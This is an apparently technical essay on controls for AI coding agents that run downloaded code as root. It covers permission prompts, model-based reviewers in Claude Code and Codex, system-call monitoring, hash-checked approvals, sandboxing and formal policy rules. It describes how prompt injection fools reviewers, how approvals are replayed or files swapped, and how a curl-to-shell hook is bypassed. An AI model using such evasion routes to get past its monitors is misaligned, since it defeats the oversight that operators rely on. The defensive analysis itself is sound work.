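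Under Anthropic's current rules, a user can approve a blocked action in conversation only if the message names the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The approval covers one action, unless the user grants it as a standing approval. Such an approval still covers a command rather than a particular file, so if the command runs code downloaded with `curl`, what runs depends on what the server sends.

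### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. For the August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

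The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, in which a model reviews commands instead of the user, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed more than four in five. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

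Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer on their own laptop. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The planted commands were not specifically downloads run as root, so neither 13.6 nor 89 per cent is a detection rate for the vendor's installer.

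Outside the study, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands, and the model that reviews requests for OpenAI's Codex approves about 99 per cent. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, whereas a prompt usually shows a single command. An owner who wants people to think about root installations should probably make those prompts rare, and show the purpose and the expected changes alongside the command.

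By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of those rules covered a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Even if a written policy requires a person to approve every privileged run, developers may therefore have already switched off that approval step.

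### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code. For each tool call, Anthropic documents a fixed order of decisions, which runs as follows with its minor exceptions left out:

1. Claude Code compares the call with the user's rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python*)`.
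2. Read-only actions and edits in the working directory run without review, except for edits to protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, called the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

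When Anthropic's server reviews the actions and returns no verdict for one of them, Claude Code denies that action. This is the right default for a privileged run because an attacker could otherwise run a command by making the review fail.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the results of those calls so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes Claude's own explanations, which, according to Anthropic, could otherwise sway the classifier toward a bad decision. A separate check scans the results for prompt injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning to what Claude reads.

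This design weakens the review of downloaded code. The classifier can judge a script that Claude writes, because the text is in a tool call, but it never receives the text of a downloaded script, which would arrive as the result of a call. It therefore judges the vendor's installer only by the command and the developer's request. CLAUDE.md is another weakness, because a planted instruction file can reach the classifier as well as the agent.

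In March, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, gave a yes or no, and a slower review with written reasoning then checked only the actions the filter had flagged. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the review reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Most of the missed actions were therefore ones that the filter had flagged and the review then allowed. The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and Anthropic has since replaced the underlying model.

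### Auto mode's rules on downloaded code

Two of the classifier's default rules apply to the install script. The first blocks commands such as `curl | bash`. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* classes this as a soft block, which can be cleared by an exception in the settings or a user message that describes the exact action. "Install the database tool" would be too general, but a developer who pastes the vendor's install command into the chat and tells Claude to run it has probably cleared the block, without anyone having looked at the script.

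An owner who doesn't want that exception can add a hard block, which no user request can clear:

```
{
  "autoMode": {
    "hard_deny": [
      "$defaults",
      "Never run downloaded code as root or with sudo"
    ]
  }
}
```

A list without the `"$defaults"` entry replaces Anthropic's built-in rules for that section, so leaving the entry out of the list of soft blocks would delete the rule on `curl | bash`. If the organisation puts this setting in its managed settings, developers can add to it but not remove it. But a model still has to interpret the sentence. For a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a rule under `permissions.deny`, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

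The second default rule allows the agent to install dependencies that the project already declares in a lock file or a manifest (a file listing the packages a project needs). Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reproduced the March 2026 version, which applied only if the agent had not modified the manifest in the same session. Without this condition, an agent could add any package to the manifest and then install it as a declared dependency. The March version also excluded package names that the agent chose itself. Anthropic's shorter current summary omits the condition about edits, but the command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the full rules for the installed version.

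The March wording of the first rule covered both `curl | bash` and running code from an outside repository that the agent had cloned earlier in the session, on the grounds that a file isn't trustworthy just because it is on the local disk. Saving the vendor's script before running it would therefore not have avoided the rule.

Willison objects that the rule allows declared dependencies with no fixed version. A project that listed LiteLLM without pinning a version could have installed one of the malicious releases that appeared on the day he was writing. The rule would have allowed this because it checks only that someone chose the package, not that the current release is safe.

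### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI starts from the sandbox, which by default gives Codex no network access, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, one setting determines whether Codex may ask to go beyond the sandbox and another determines who answers:

```
approval_policy = "on-request"
approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"
```

With these values, a separate Codex agent answers approval requests in place of the user. A more detailed policy can send only some kinds of request for approval. With `approval_policy = "never"`, Codex makes no approval requests, and only the sandbox settings limit what it can do.

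Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. An installation that writes to `/usr/local/bin` would normally need approval.

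The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely damage. Trębacz and colleagues keep it separate from the main agent because that agent is trying to finish a task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer is supposed to block untrusted code but, like auto mode, may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

On OpenAI's own synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of prompt-injection attacks that aimed to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for attacks fell to 90.2 per cent with deletions and data tampering included, mostly because Auto-review rated the extra cases too minor to block.

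Anthropic paid for a comparison by an outside testing firm, Trajectory Labs. Anthropic reports that the firm ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using browser tools it had built itself. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

That result is due more to the models than to the reviewers. With no reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time without a reviewer, and Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of those that would otherwise have worked. The scenarios involved data theft, fraud and phishing, not installers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

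Researchers have published demonstrations in which downloaded code got past a model reviewer. OpenAI's red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, also misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A later section compares auto mode with a monitor that follows formal rules.

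### AgentBouncer: approving system calls

A review of the command alone can't show what the installer will do once it starts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) moves the decision to the system calls that a program makes while it runs. When a program tries to open a file, start another program or use the network, the Linux kernel pauses the call until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. A denied call fails with a permission error, and the program can continue without it.

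A model judges whether each call is necessary for the user's task and whether it is safe. It denies unsafe actions even when they are necessary. The less obvious the need for an action, the more certain its safety must be. The decision on the same action can therefore depend on the task. For example, adding a line to a shell startup file is reasonable if the user wants to change the command path, but not if the user wants to update a README.

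Consulting a model about every system call would take far too long, since a typical task in tests of AgentBouncer involved about 28,000 decisions. A fixed list of 60 allowed patterns settled 97 per cent of them, and AgentBouncer reused earlier answers for most of the rest, so the model had to decide only about eight times per task. Network requests go through a proxy that decrypts them so that the model can judge the full address and contents.

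Joos and Pradel combined 85 attack goals with ordinary programming tasks and delivered each attack in four ways: an injected instruction, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a repository whose tests hid the attack. Several attacks targeted files that only root can normally change, such as `/etc/gshadow`, which stores group password hashes.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, % | Tasks solved without an attack, % | Harmless tool calls that failed, % |
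|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41 | 71.47 | – |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules | 28.82 | 63.53 | 25.87 |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model judges each tool call | 11.47 | 1.18 | 71.57 |
| Drift: a model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.53 | 67.06 | 1.04 |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews events afterwards | 33.82 | 76.47 | 2.48 |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59 | 72.94 | 0.25 |

Drift let through every attack that used a planted script, a malicious tool or a poisoned repository, because the tool calls themselves looked harmless. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing so much that the agent could hardly work. AgentSentinel monitors what programs do but reacts afterwards. In one test it correctly flagged the deletion of `/etc/gshadow` and killed the process, but the file was already gone.

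To see what the model contributed, Joos and Pradel ran AgentBouncer with only the fixed list and denied everything else. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8 per cent of its tasks. The model let legitimate work through but also let some attacks succeed. It added about 47 seconds and a third of a US cent to each task.

Most of the successful attacks were steps that look innocent on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The model also doesn't receive what a program writes to a file, and 5 of 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell startup file succeeded. Unlike auto mode, AgentBouncer gives its model the agent's explanation of each tool call, which an attacker may be able to influence. Attacks that injected text into the task succeeded 14 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for other attacks.

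This kind of review could stop the vendor's installer from reading SSH keys while still letting it write the database tool to `/usr/local/bin`. It would help much less if the tool itself were malicious, because the task requires writing a program to that path. Joos and Pradel chose both the attacks and the defence and tested only one agent, though they left known attack targets out of the fixed list to avoid favouring their own system.

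### Re-checking the approval before execution

Approval may also fail after the decision, if something changes the file or reuses the approval. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. A planner drafts the action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor with the necessary privileges carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the records. The gate applies 17 fixed rules without using a model. It can allow an action, deny it or refer it to a person, and it treats no reply as a refusal.

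When the gate approves a file, it records the file's hash. The executor computes the hash again just before running the file and refuses to run it if the hash has changed. The executor also marks the approval as used so that it can't be reused. The gate, its rules and the records are stored where the agent can't write.

Jing added both checks after finding that the system failed without them. An early version tied the approval to a description of the action, and two of seven attempts to swap the file after approval deleted a test file. Of 31 attacks on approvals in the full benchmark, the system blocked 61.3 per cent without the executor's hash check and 90.3 per cent with it. Another version, which let the agent reuse approvals, blocked only 77.8 per cent of attempts to replay an old one. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100 per cent.

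Jing also tested 117 disguised dangerous commands that could run. Direct execution permitted 98.3 per cent of them, a gate that matches text in commands permitted 43.6 per cent, and the full set of roles permitted 30.8 per cent. Adding the operating system's sandbox reduced this to 7.7 per cent, which means much of the protection came from confinement. The complete system also refused 6 of 54 harmless operations (11.1 per cent) because the sandbox allowed fewer locations than the gate did.

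The 7.7 per cent figure relies on a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 suitable commands in the real sandbox, five took effect, which is almost the same rate, but the simulation had not predicted any of those five. All the tests ran on one Windows machine and did not cover compromised software suppliers.

Jing instructed three hosted models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but they permitted between 89.8 and 100 per cent of 59 disguised commands. This overstates how permissive they were, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. When asked five times about each case in the wider set of 150, the models gave the same answer every time in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An agent that may resubmit a refused command could therefore get a different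 answer without changing the command.

The root-owned helper program for verified installers could be the executor here. The approval record would go in a directory the agent can't write to, since otherwise the agent could approve its own script. The helper would take the expected hash from that record, check the time limit and delete the record before starting the script. If the installation then crashed, the developer would have to approve it again, but no unused approval would be left behind.

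## Whether code must be both verified and sandboxed

An approval can require a matching hash, a sandbox or both. Strictly requiring both would stop an agent from installing a signed security update on the laptop, or from trying an unknown script in a temporary virtual machine, even though it seems the cautious choice for code that runs as root.

### Four combinations

| | Confined in a sandbox | Run on the host |
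|---|---|---|
| Verified | A signed agent skill in a sandbox that the kernel enforces | A signed Debian package installed as root |
| Unverified | An unknown installer run as root in a disposable virtual machine without credentials | The vendor's `sudo bash` line, or a skill from an open marketplace |

The program nono uses both safeguards for agents. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), nono confines processes with Landlock or Seatbelt and uses Sigstore to sign the instruction bundles that agents load. The signature covers only the bundle, not a program that the agent later downloads because of it.

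Most Linux machines get their software by installing verified code directly on the host. Once `apt` has checked a package against the signed index, any scripts in the package run as root without a sandbox.

Running unverified code in a sandbox is common. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes container and microVM workspaces that separate an agent's actions from the host and make its runs easier to reproduce and audit. If such a workspace is a virtual machine with no credentials or private data, a hostile script running there as root has little to steal. The script could still attack other machines, so the workspace needs a network filter outside the virtual machine.

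The last combination is code that is neither verified nor sandboxed. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that users of the agent OpenClaw install skills themselves, often with no central review. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers disguised hundreds of malicious skills as wallet, trading and productivity tools and planted them on the ClawHub marketplace.

A strict rule permits only code that is both verified and sandboxed. A rule that distinguishes between cases can also permit code that is only verified or only sandboxed, but it must set further conditions for each.

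### The strict rule and the rule by cases

The main argument for requiring both verification and sandboxing is that they stop different attacks. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996) called code signing and sandboxing "complementary rather than competitive". A sandbox can limit the damage from a malicious release that has a valid build record, as the malicious releases of TanStack and keyv did. Verification keeps a lookalike package from running, so the package can't attack the sandbox. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) recommends verifying skills, scripts, dependencies and remote files before use, and sandboxing operations that may be risky. An installer that runs as root would nearly always count as risky.

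The strict rule is also harder to bypass with a false claim. Under a rule that varies by case, a misled agent might describe a virtual machine as disposable when it shares a folder with the laptop, so the harness would have to check that description itself.

However, requiring code to be both verified and sandboxed blocks some work that makes machines safer. The fix for the Copy Fail flaw was a new kernel, which does not protect the host if the agent installs it only in a sandbox. An agent following this rule therefore could not repair the kernel that its own sandbox depends on. The rule would also prevent the agent from running an unknown script in isolation to learn what it does.

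An agent can satisfy the strict rule's wording with a weak check and a weak sandbox. For example, it could check a script against a hash from the vendor's own page, then run it in a default Docker container that shares the developer's home directory. Neither safeguard would stop an attacker who controls the vendor's site. Running an unverified script in an empty virtual machine breaks the rule but is much safer.

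The two rules give these results for the install script:

| Request | Strict rule | Rule by cases |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's original line, on the laptop | Refuse | Refuse |
| The script without a trusted hash, in a disposable virtual machine | Refuse | Allow |
| The script with a matching hash, in a virtual machine | Allow | Allow |
| The script with a matching hash, on the laptop | Refuse | Allow if further conditions hold |

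A supporter of the strict rule could reply that the agent should install the database tool in a virtual machine and copy only the finished program to the laptop. If the developer always runs it under an ordinary account, no downloaded code runs as root outside the sandbox. This works for the database tool, but not for a kernel driver, which ends up running unconfined on the host even after a trial in a sandbox.

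### ActiveX and Java applets

Browser makers faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when web pages began to include programs that ran on the visitor's computer.

Microsoft's ActiveX let web pages install controls, which were small programs in machine code. It relied on signatures, checked by a system called Authenticode. Hopwood pointed out in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security* (1997) that a control either had full permissions or didn't run. In autumn 1996 the programmer Fred McLain demonstrated the danger with Internet Exploder, a control that shut down Windows 95 after ten seconds. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, McLain signed it with an ordinary certificate for individual publishers, which cost $20 a year.

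Openly hostile ActiveX controls turned out to be rare. CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), which summarises a meeting of twenty invited experts, treats flaws in legitimate controls as the greater danger. Attackers could offer victims an old, flawed version of a control that still had a valid signature.

IntraApp, a signed control, was dangerous even when it worked as designed. It ran programs from a list, and the web page determined where the list came from. Hopwood saw that an attacker could put IntraApp on a page with a harmless-looking icon and make it run a program of the attacker's choice. A verified installer has the same weakness if it accepts an option that names the download server, because the installer's hash is the same whichever server the agent chooses. The owner should therefore specify the installer's options and environment variables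 as well as its hash.

Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser in 2015. Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) explains that newer web standards had greatly reduced the need for it. Office kept ActiveX for longer, with a prompt before controls ran. In April 2025 Microsoft began disabling the controls by default because attackers could trick users into enabling a dangerous one (Patel, *ActiveX disabled by default in Microsoft 365*, 2025).

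The first Java applets relied on the sandbox alone. In version 1.0 of the Java Development Kit, local code had full access to the machine, while a downloaded applet had restricted access to files and could connect only to the server it came from. Users didn't have to judge the publisher, but their security depended on the sandbox working. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach soon reported a significant number of flaws in Java and the browsers that ran it. Some were programming errors, and others came from unintended interactions between browser features.

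Attackers kept finding such flaws in later versions. *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, by Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, examined 87 public exploits. Fraunhofer IEM, a research institute involved in the study, says Java was cybercriminals' main route of attack in 2013 and 2014.

### Java 2 and limited rights

JDK 1.1 introduced a crude rule by cases. As *Java Security Architecture* describes, an applet with a trusted signature ran with the full access of local code, while an unsigned applet stayed in the sandbox. Java 2, which began with JDK 1.2, allowed something in between. Gong, Mueller and colleagues, in *Going Beyond the Sandbox*, describe an architecture in which a configurable policy gives each piece of code specific rights. A rule for the database tool might look like this:

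```
grant signedBy "vendor" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/opt/dbtool/-", "read,write";
};
```

Code signed with the key stored as `vendor` may then read and write files below `/opt/dbtool`, in addition to what the sandbox already allows. The signature grants only the permissions listed in the policy.

*WebAgents* (2026) returns to this idea, describing an agent package as "a signed program, not a capability grant". The user's own software controls which tools and credentials the package receives. But the format excludes shell scripts and machine code, so the vendor's installer could not be such a package.

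Java 2 came closest to requiring both safeguards, but few developers used it as intended. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, developers had to list every permission a program needed, and it was often easiest to grant them all. The checks also slowed programs down. *JEP 411* may stress these drawbacks because it argued for removing a feature that took a lot of work to maintain, but it names only a handful of applications that came with their own policy files.

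Java's developers permanently disabled the mechanism in JDK 24 (Mullan and Buckley, 2024, *JEP 486*) and removed applets from JDK 26. OpenJDK now favours isolating the whole Java program from outside, for example with containers or hypervisors. For desktop software, *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* (Race, 2025) recommends native installers, which put a Java program on the machine like any other application.

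Browsers still routinely run downloaded JavaScript in a sandbox, normally without requiring a signature from its author. Programs that need more access to the machine usually come as installers, which are often signed and run directly on the host. A strict rule requiring both verification and sandboxing would forbid both practices. Their success is only indirect evidence about agents, because ActiveX and applets also declined for reasons other than security, and JavaScript on a web page never needs root.

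### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed an alternative to both signatures and sandboxes, in which the program comes with a proof that it is safe in a defined sense:

1. The operating system's kernel publishes a safety policy, for instance on which parts of memory a program may read or write.
2. The program's author supplies the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
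3. The kernel checks the proof against the program. If the proof holds, the program runs with no further checks.

Whoever writes the program must do the hard work of finding a proof that it obeys the policy, while the kernel only has to check that proof. Necula and Lee emphasise that the kernel needs no cryptography or trusted third party. If someone alters the program, either the proof fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

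Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those made with three established methods, including a safe programming language.

Ordinary software still doesn't come with such proofs. Linux checks small eBPF programs before loading them into the kernel, but it does the analysis itself and requires no proof from the programmer. For the vendor's installer, someone would first have to write a formal policy defining acceptable changes to the machine. A proof might then show that the installer writes only to `/usr/local/bin/dbtool`, but not that the program it puts there isn't malicious, unless the policy also defined malicious behaviour.

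### When both safeguards fail together

Where the task permits both safeguards, the benefit of the second depends on how often they fail together. As an illustration, suppose that 1 in 1,000 verified packages is malicious and that the sandbox fails to contain 1 malicious package in 100. Nobody measured these rates; they only make the arithmetic easy:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Among 100,000 verified packages, 100 would be malicious and one of those would escape. But this holds only if the two failures are independent, meaning that malicious packages that pass verification are no better at escaping than those that don't. Without that assumption, the calculation needs the escape rate for the malicious packages that passed:

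P(malicious and escapes | verified) = P(malicious | verified) × P(escapes | malicious, verified)

Suppose 20 of the 100 malicious packages come from attackers who can escape the sandbox. All 20 escape, along with 1 per cent of the other 80, for an average of 20.8 escapes. The combined rate is about 1 in 4,800, roughly 21 times the first estimate. If every attacker who passes verification can also escape, the rate is 1 in 1,000 and the sandbox adds no protection.

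Capable attackers push the rate in that direction. Verification mostly stops weaker attackers, and those who get past it are more likely to have an exploit for the kernel or the hypervisor. They can also download a popular sandbox, test their package against it and publish only once it escapes. Against Sandlock, they would look for the kernel flaws that Wang and Zheng exclude from its threat model.

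The owner's setup can also make verification and the sandbox fail together. The sandbox is software that someone installs and updates, so an attacker who takes over the publisher of both the tool and the sandbox could compromise both. If the policy gives verified code a looser sandbox, a malicious package that passes verification also faces fewer limits. Hopwood described a related attack on signed Java archives, in which an attacker adds unsigned code to an archive and uses it to exploit the signed code.

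An owner can weaken these links by applying the same sandbox to verified and unverified code, choosing a virtual machine over a container, and waiting before installing new releases. A sandbox is well worth having even when failures are partly dependent. In the example with 20 prepared attackers, it still contains 79 of the 100 malicious packages. But relying on the figure of 1 in 100,000 to decide whether to let an agent install software unattended would be a mistake.

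### Conditions by case

A rule by cases is the better choice, provided it requires both safeguards wherever the task permits them. For code that runs as root, and once the need for root is clear, the conditions would be:

| Case | Verification | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable virtual machine, nothing kept | Optional | Required, without credentials and with a network filter outside | A standing approval is enough |
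| Virtual machine, finished program copied out | Required for the program before it leaves | Required for the installer | Once for each version |
| Signed package from a permitted archive, on the host | Required, with a minimum age except for security fixes | Trial run for important machines | A standing list of packages |
| Any other installer, on the host | Required for the installer, its options and everything it downloads | Trial run required | A person, for this exact run |
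| Unverified code, on the host | Missing, so refuse | – | Cannot replace verification |

In the second case, any program that an unverified installer produces is also unverified, so the owner has to check it separately or keep it in the sandbox.

When the host itself has to change, as it does for a driver, the risk in the illustrative figures goes back from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The owner can reduce it by accepting fewer publishers and older releases, and should prepare for the remaining cases before anything runs as root:

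1. Use the distribution's own signed package if there is one.
2. Otherwise, verify the vendor's files, rehearse the installation in a virtual machine, and have a person approve the exact files and commands.
3. Save a backup where root on this machine can't change it, and remove any credentials the machine doesn't need.
4. Copy the approved files into place and load the driver with the host's own commands. Run the vendor's installer on the host only if copying can't do the job.
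5. Start the machine from separate, trusted media and compare its system files, root services and agent settings with the approved changes. Restore the backup if anything else has changed.

If the owner has no trustworthy hash or signature for the driver, the agent should stop after the sandbox test and report what is missing, because a clean test can't replace verification.

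## Rules over commands and the order of tool calls

The conditions for each case take effect only if software applies them to every tool call. The simplest way is to compare each command with a pattern and block the ones that match.

### Blocking a download piped into a shell

Martin Monperrus of KTH, a university in Stockholm, built such a check for Claude Code. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, uses a hook that runs before each shell call and can block it. The hook doesn't search the command's text for `| bash`. It passes the command to the scanner Semgrep, which parses the shell syntax and looks for a pipeline with a download program on the left and a shell on the right:

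```
pattern:  $FETCH ... | $SHELL
$FETCH:   curl or wget
$SHELL:   bash, sh, zsh, dash, ksh, fish, csh, tcsh, ash or busybox
```

The pattern matches regardless of the options, address, quoting or line breaks. Monperrus tried seven commands. The hook blocked the five that piped a download into a shell and allowed the other two, `echo hello` and a `curl` command that saved a script to a file.

None of the seven contained `sudo`. The vendor's line pipes into `sudo`, with `bash` as its argument, and `sudo` isn't on the list of shells, so the published rule probably lets the line through. An owner can extend the pattern to cover `sudo`, but `bash -c "$(curl -fsSL vendor.example/install.sh)"` runs the same script without a pipe. The hook's default is also wrong for a privileged run, because it allows a call if it can't extract the command, for instance when the small program it uses for this is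 missing.

Monperrus points out a simpler gap, which is that an agent can save the script with one command and run it with a second, and neither command matches the pattern. This is slightly better than the pipe because the developer or the agent can read the file before running it, but the code is no more trustworthy. Monperrus concludes that the hook helps by blocking the most dangerous pattern but doesn't solve the problem of running untrusted remote scripts. Comparing the file with a published checksum would be a stronger control, though Monperrus notes that publishers rarely provide one.

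A list of forbidden command strings cannot be complete because there are too many ways to write the same command. A better rule would depend on the file, the account that runs it, and what has happened to the file so far.

### Rules over a single tool call

A rule on shell calls can test only the text of the command. The owner can instead give the agent a separate tool for running installers, here called `RunFile`, which starts the root-owned helper program. Each `RunFile` call has separate fields for the file's hash, the account and whether the run is in a sandbox.

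Cedar, the policy language that Rex uses, suits calls like this. A `permit` rule allows requests that match it, and a `forbid` rule blocks them. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` always overrides a `permit`, whatever order the rules are in. A strict rule for the install script might look like this:

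```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"RunFile",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"RunFile",
  resource
)
when { context.input.account == "root" }
unless {
  ["<hash of install.sh>"].contains(context.input.sha256) &&
  context.input.sandboxed == true
};
```

The first rule lets the agent run files. The second blocks it from running a file as root unless the file's hash is on the owner's list and the run is in a sandbox. If the agent tries to gain root with another tool, neither rule permits the call, so Cedar denies it by default.

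The values in the request have to come from a source the agent can't influence. In AWS's shop example, the customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't change, but the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. An agent that supplies the hash could give the approved one for a different file, so the helper has to recompute the hash before it runs the file. The harness has to set the account and the sandbox itself.

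Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which makes its rules easy to analyse. AWS's analysis tool turns them into formulas and can find a rule that never permits anything, two rules that conflict, or a change that loosens a policy by accident. In one example, someone adds a second condition to the exception in a `permit` rule. The exception now applies less often, so the rule permits more, even though the change looks stricter.

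The research systems AgentSpec and Progent also apply rules to agents' calls. An AgentSpec rule combines a trigger, the conditions to test and the action to take, such as refusing the call. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes both systems as monitors that judge individual calls and lack the memory needed for rules that span several steps.

The Cedar rule above has no memory of earlier requests, so it can't allow an approved installer to run once and then refuse an identical second request. The request also doesn't show whether the file came from the internet, so the rule blocks even a maintenance script that the owner wrote and wants the agent to run as root.

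### Adding memory

Temporal logic can express conditions on earlier events. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced it around 1960 under the name Tense Logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), and computer scientists later adopted it for describing how programs behave. The strict rule that code must be both verified and sandboxed, with approval added, looks like this:

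```
∀h □( run(h, root) ∧ ◇⁻download(h)
      ⇒ ◇⁻verified(h) ∧ ◇⁻approved(h, root) ∧ confined(h) )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀h | For every file hash h |
| □ | At every step |
| ∧ | And |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ◇⁻ | At some earlier step |

In words, a file with hash h that the agent downloaded earlier may run as root only if the harness has already verified h, someone has already approved h for root, and the run is in a sandbox. The last condition has no ◇⁻ because it concerns the run that is about to start. Li and colleagues use the same two temporal symbols for rules such as □(handoff ⇒ ◇⁻validOutput), which requires an agent to validate its output before handing it over.

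Because h is a hash and not a file name, a different script saved as `install.sh` needs its own verification.

The formula also lets an approval last forever, because "approved at some earlier step" never stops being true. The condition fresh(h), used below, prevents this by requiring that someone approved h for root within the last ten minutes and that no root run of h on the host has started since that approval.

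### The rule by cases

The strict formula also refuses a signed security update on the host and an unknown script in an empty virtual machine, which are the reasons for preferring a rule by cases. With ∨ for "or", that rule becomes:

```
∀h □( run(h, root) ∧ ◇⁻download(h) ⇒
        disposable(h)
      ∨ ( ◇⁻verified(h) ∧ listed(h) )
      ∨ ( ◇⁻verified(h) ∧ ◇⁻rehearsed(h) ∧ fresh(h) ) )
```

Here disposable(h) and listed(h) stand for the conditions that the earlier table of cases gives for a disposable virtual machine and for a package from a permitted archive. The last line covers any other installer on the host, and rehearsed(h) means that the owner has accepted the changes from a trial run. If someone wants to copy a finished program p out of a virtual machine, a second rule applies:

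```
∀p □( copyOut(p) ⇒ ◇⁻verified(p) ∧ ◇⁻approved(p) )
```

Suppose the developer wants the vendor's tool on the laptop, and the harness records these events:

1. download(h): the agent saves `install.sh`, whose hash is h.
2. verified(h): the harness finds that h matches the value the owner stored.
3. run(h, root) in a disposable virtual machine. The first case permits this.
4. rehearsed(h): the owner inspects the changes and accepts them.
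5. approved(h, root): the developer approves one run on the laptop.

The agent then requests run(h, root) on the laptop. The run isn't in a disposable machine and the script isn't a listed package, so the first two cases fail. But the history contains a verification and an accepted trial run of h, and the approval is two minutes old and unused, so the third case holds and the harness starts the installer. Under the strict formula, the harness would have refused both root runs, because nobody had approved the trial yet and the installation was outside a sandbox.

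Suppose that after step 5 the agent reads on the vendor's page that a new version is out. It downloads the script again to the same place, and the harness records download(k), because the new file has a different hash. The agent then requests run(k, root) on the laptop. The harness refuses, even though the developer just approved the same command with the same file name, because the history contains no verification, trial or approval of k and so none of the three cases is met. The agent can still try k in a disposable virtual machine or report that the vendor has changed the script.

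### Why a harness can enforce the rule during a run

According to Li and colleagues, Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program and stop it. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it.

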